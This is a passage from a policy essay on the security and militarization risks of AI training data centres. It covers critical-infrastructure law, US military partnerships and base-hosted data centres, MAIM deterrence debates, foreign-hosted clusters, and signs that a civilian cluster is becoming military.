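The norm against damaging critical infrastructure, like most infrastructure law, does not cover the copying of weights, and a cluster used only for training arguably provides no service to the public. The norms are also voluntary, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American water and energy systems began after China had agreed to them. UNIDIR suggests that states use the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on cybersecurity, to discuss how to protect infrastructure with both civilian and military users. Until states agree on firmer rules there, designation helps a government protest an attack but gives it little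 power to stop one.

### How protection could lead to military use

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that these centres were meant to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly RAND's SL5. The plan did not require commercial training clusters to meet the same standard.

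Almost a year later, the American Security Project found that the promised standards did not yet exist. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson followed in July 2026 as a first response to the plan, and the public comment period closed on 25 September. But NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve, so even a finished version might not bind the facilities the plan was meant to cover.

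The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a roadmap for supplying national security agencies with enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities. It gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. It is not publicly known whether officials met either deadline.

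The partnerships could include threat intelligence, staff vetting, simulated attacks, and better physical and digital security for data centres. This is much of the help a developer needs to reach the higher security levels, and it comes mainly from military and intelligence agencies. Under the same memorandum, those agencies must quickly adopt the most advanced AI models. The memorandum does not require a company to accept military work in return for security help, but the officials offering the help would often work for agencies that are also the company's customers.

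Once a company has accepted the help, military work becomes easier to take on. Suppose the tenant of the example cluster spends $200 million a year on isolated networks, guards and security-cleared staff to protect its weights. A rival without these protections would have to pay for them before it could compete for classified work. The tenant's directors might reasonably see little reason to turn down a customer whose hardest requirements they already meet.

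In most documented cases the reverse happens, and companies build secure sites because they want government customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. In July the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced a cloud for intelligence and defence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The cloud will run in facilities accredited for secret work.

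Building data centres on military land is another route to military use. In March, the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) named two companies that would negotiate to build on its bases. The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for everything, and the sites would start operating in fiscal years 2027 and 2029. In exchange, the Army would get a share of the computing power for AI weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026).

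These would be commercial data centres on military land, doing both commercial and military work. Under the law of armed conflict, that mixture is dangerous for the commercial part. In a May letter to the army, Escobar (2026), the member of Congress for El Paso, objected that the Fort Bliss site would be beside the base's fence and close to homes. Army representatives had said that sites further inside the base could interfere with training and testing. The project could approach 2,500 MW, more than eight times the example cluster, but the army had not finished its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments.

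More such sites may follow. In November the army offered land at nine bases for power plants and data centres on 25-year leases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The army will reject any data centre proposal that does not include a power plant. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) explains that the government may also keep ownership and inspection rights on federal land. These rights would give it more power over a developer than a landlord usually has.

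| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Military and intelligence agencies help secure AI companies | Ordered in June; results not public |
| Commercial AI runs in facilities for secret work | Companies have announced it |
| The army gets computing power in exchange for land | Reported; the March deals were not final |
| A civilian cluster takes military work because it is already secure | Conjecture |
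| Critical infrastructure status causes that change | Conjecture |

The last two steps are plausible, but I know of no training cluster that has gone through them. The United States has not created a critical infrastructure sector for AI, so there is no American example yet.

### Would rivals sabotage a project that was too far ahead?

So far, the known strikes on data centres have been part of ordinary wars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a different motive. It argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could gain a lasting advantage over every other state. Rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would openly bid for dominance.

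This is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states will feel the urge to sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that urge into deterrence.

The theory depends on rivals knowing when to act. MIRI, which itself wants to prevent superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* that the theory assumes some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. If the dangerous step comes quickly, or looks like ordinary research, the threat may come too late. Satellite images can show how many cooling units a site has, but not whether its training methods have improved. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the difficulty of observation its central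 objection.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that the threat would produce stability. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one side can always do better by changing only its own behaviour. On that view, uncertainty about who is ahead makes miscalculation more likely.

I find the critics more persuasive on the stability of deterrence than on states' motives for attack. From outside, a successful training run looks much like an unsuccessful one, whereas a nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. But a state that is frightened enough could bomb a data centre even if deterrence is unstable, so whoever designs protection for a cluster has to consider what might frighten states.

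### How a rival might read a hardened cluster

Some simple arithmetic shows why hardening can both prevent an attack and provoke one. Suppose a rival values avoiding permanent domination at 100 and expects a strike to cost it 20 in retaliation and lost trade. The strike is worthwhile if

*chance that the project brings domination × chance that the strike prevents it × 100 > 20*

If a strike on the unprotected cluster would work 80 per cent of the time, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 25 per cent. If hardening cuts the strike's chance of success to 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the cluster is safer because attacking it is less worthwhile.

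Now suppose the rival learns that the owner will move the cluster into a mountain next year, where a strike would work only 10 per cent of the time. After the move, a strike would not be worthwhile, however much the rival feared domination. A rival that puts the chance of domination at 30 per cent therefore has a reason to attack this year. It may also raise that estimate, because owners do not usually put clusters inside mountains for ordinary commercial work.

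The numbers are invented, and real governments do not decide this way. They also have other choices, such as negotiating, stealing the technology or building faster. But the arithmetic suggests that the most dangerous period is between announcing very strong defences and completing them.

Some protections are more likely than others to alarm a rival. Staff checks, better locks and limits on outgoing data mainly stop thieves, and banks use some of them too. They leave the site as easy to bomb as before. Deep bunkers and missile defences make it much harder to stop the work by force, so a rival is more likely to see them as preparation for a decisive lead. The UAE is considering both for its AI campus after being attacked, which is an ordinary reason to want them. A rival that had not attacked anyone might be more suspicious of a similar bunker in Nevada.

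Even protection against theft has a drawback, because it makes the project harder for foreign spies to observe. Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights kept from terrorists and other rogue actors while rivals remain able to disable a dangerous project. A government that adopted their strategy would need to secure the weights tightly but limit the building's physical defences. It would also need some way to reassure rivals about what was going on inside, such as agreed inspections, and no such arrangement exists.

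A government that rejects MAIM can still reduce the risk that a rival misreads its protections. It can explain what they are for, introduce them without long advance publicity, and start with the ones an ordinary company would also want. It should not leave a cluster exposed to saboteurs merely to reassure a rival that may not be thinking about MAIM.

### When the cluster is in another country

If the example cluster were in a Gulf state, responsibility for it would be divided. The host government would control the airspace and the police, while an American company would own the chips and the US government might consider the weights a national asset. A foreign drone strike on the building would be an attack on the host's territory. Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain put Iran in an armed conflict with those countries, regardless of who owned the servers.

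Each government can designate the site under its own law, but an American designation would not give American forces the right to defend it in another country. The American Security Project finds that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad, or who is liable if they fail during a conflict. Both governments could therefore consider the company's cluster critical without having promised to protect it.

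Brookings warns that if many costly clusters end up abroad, host governments could use them as leverage in diplomatic disputes. The United States might also take on new defence commitments to protect them. Commercial construction could then lead to military involvement even if the chips were never used for military purposes. Brookings compares this situation, with reservations, to American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan.

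The danger to a data centre depends partly on whether it trains models or runs them. Armed forces want fast answers during operations, so they have a reason to run finished models near the fighting. Training can happen almost anywhere, so an American developer has less reason to put its most valuable training cluster within range of a hostile state. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception, as Just Security notes. A commercial site in the Gulf is therefore less likely to hold American military secrets, though the host country's own forces might use it.

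UNIDIR points out that cloud computing can spread an army's work into neutral countries, which could tempt an enemy to attack there and widen the conflict. A host country should therefore know whether any foreign armed force will use the cluster, and be able to refuse that use. The two governments and the company should settle this before construction, along with who defends the site and who may order the weights erased in an emergency, because negotiations will be harder after an attack.

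### The case for strong protection under civilian control

Leaving clusters weakly protected to avoid any appearance of militarization would also be dangerous. Commercial data centres are large, fragile and built to withstand storms and power cuts rather than war. An enemy that wants to cause expensive damage with cheap drones may choose them because they are easier to hit than an air base. Spies are also unlikely to spare a poorly guarded model because it is civilian.

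According to Brookings, even reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences may not reliably stop repeated drone swarms. But most of the protection a cluster needs in peacetime does not require the military.

Civilian agencies can manage armed protection. Private armed guards protect American nuclear power stations under rules set by a civilian regulator, and Britain has a special armed police force for its civil nuclear sites. A civilian agency can also lead on AI standards while drawing on military experience, as NIST did at its July workshop, where Pentagon computing staff chaired some sessions.

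Civilian oversight of critical infrastructure is rarely fully separate from defence and intelligence agencies. Australia's home affairs department runs its critical infrastructure regime, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which can step in during an attack, reports to the defence minister. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A government that excluded all such agencies would lose the help of the people who know most about foreign hackers. A government can instead keep a civilian agency in charge and forbid the others to use their access for anything except defending the site.

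### Signs that a cluster is becoming military

Since the change could happen gradually, outsiders need things to watch for. None of the signs below proves much alone.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | American position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry becomes the lead agency | It has the most relevant expertise | No AI sector exists, but military and intelligence agencies lead the June security partnerships |
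| Secret work runs on the site | The work is small and physically separate | Companies have agreed to supply classified networks and facilities |
| Troops guard the site | There is a specific, temporary threat | The army plans to host commercial sites on its bases |
| Foreign staff lose access | A particular person is a security risk | In June the government briefly barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models |
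| The company can't withdraw or change its model | The army needs reliable software | The June memorandum tells agencies to secure this through contracts or other means |

The choice of lead agency is the easiest sign to observe, and the evidence from the United States is mixed. The White House memorandum's paragraph on security partnerships mentions neither CISA nor its parent department, Homeland Security. CISA's formal title would mean little if Congress later made it the lead agency for AI but developers kept getting their real help from the Pentagon.

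Restrictions on foreign staff are easy to misread because ordinary security includes checks on individuals with access to the weights. A ban by nationality that also covers people without access looks much more like a rule for a weapons programme. Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, so excluding all of them from the example cluster would damage both the tenant's research and its secrecy.

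The last sign deserves more attention. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services, which it could do because it still controlled them. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, 2026).

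An army has good reason not to want its software switched off during a battle. But if the example cluster had to keep running to support that software, the tenant could no longer make the site civilian again by ending the military work, and an enemy would know this. A contract can avoid this by letting the army run its own copy of the finished model on separate military servers. The army would then keep the version it depends on without the training cluster having a continuing military use.
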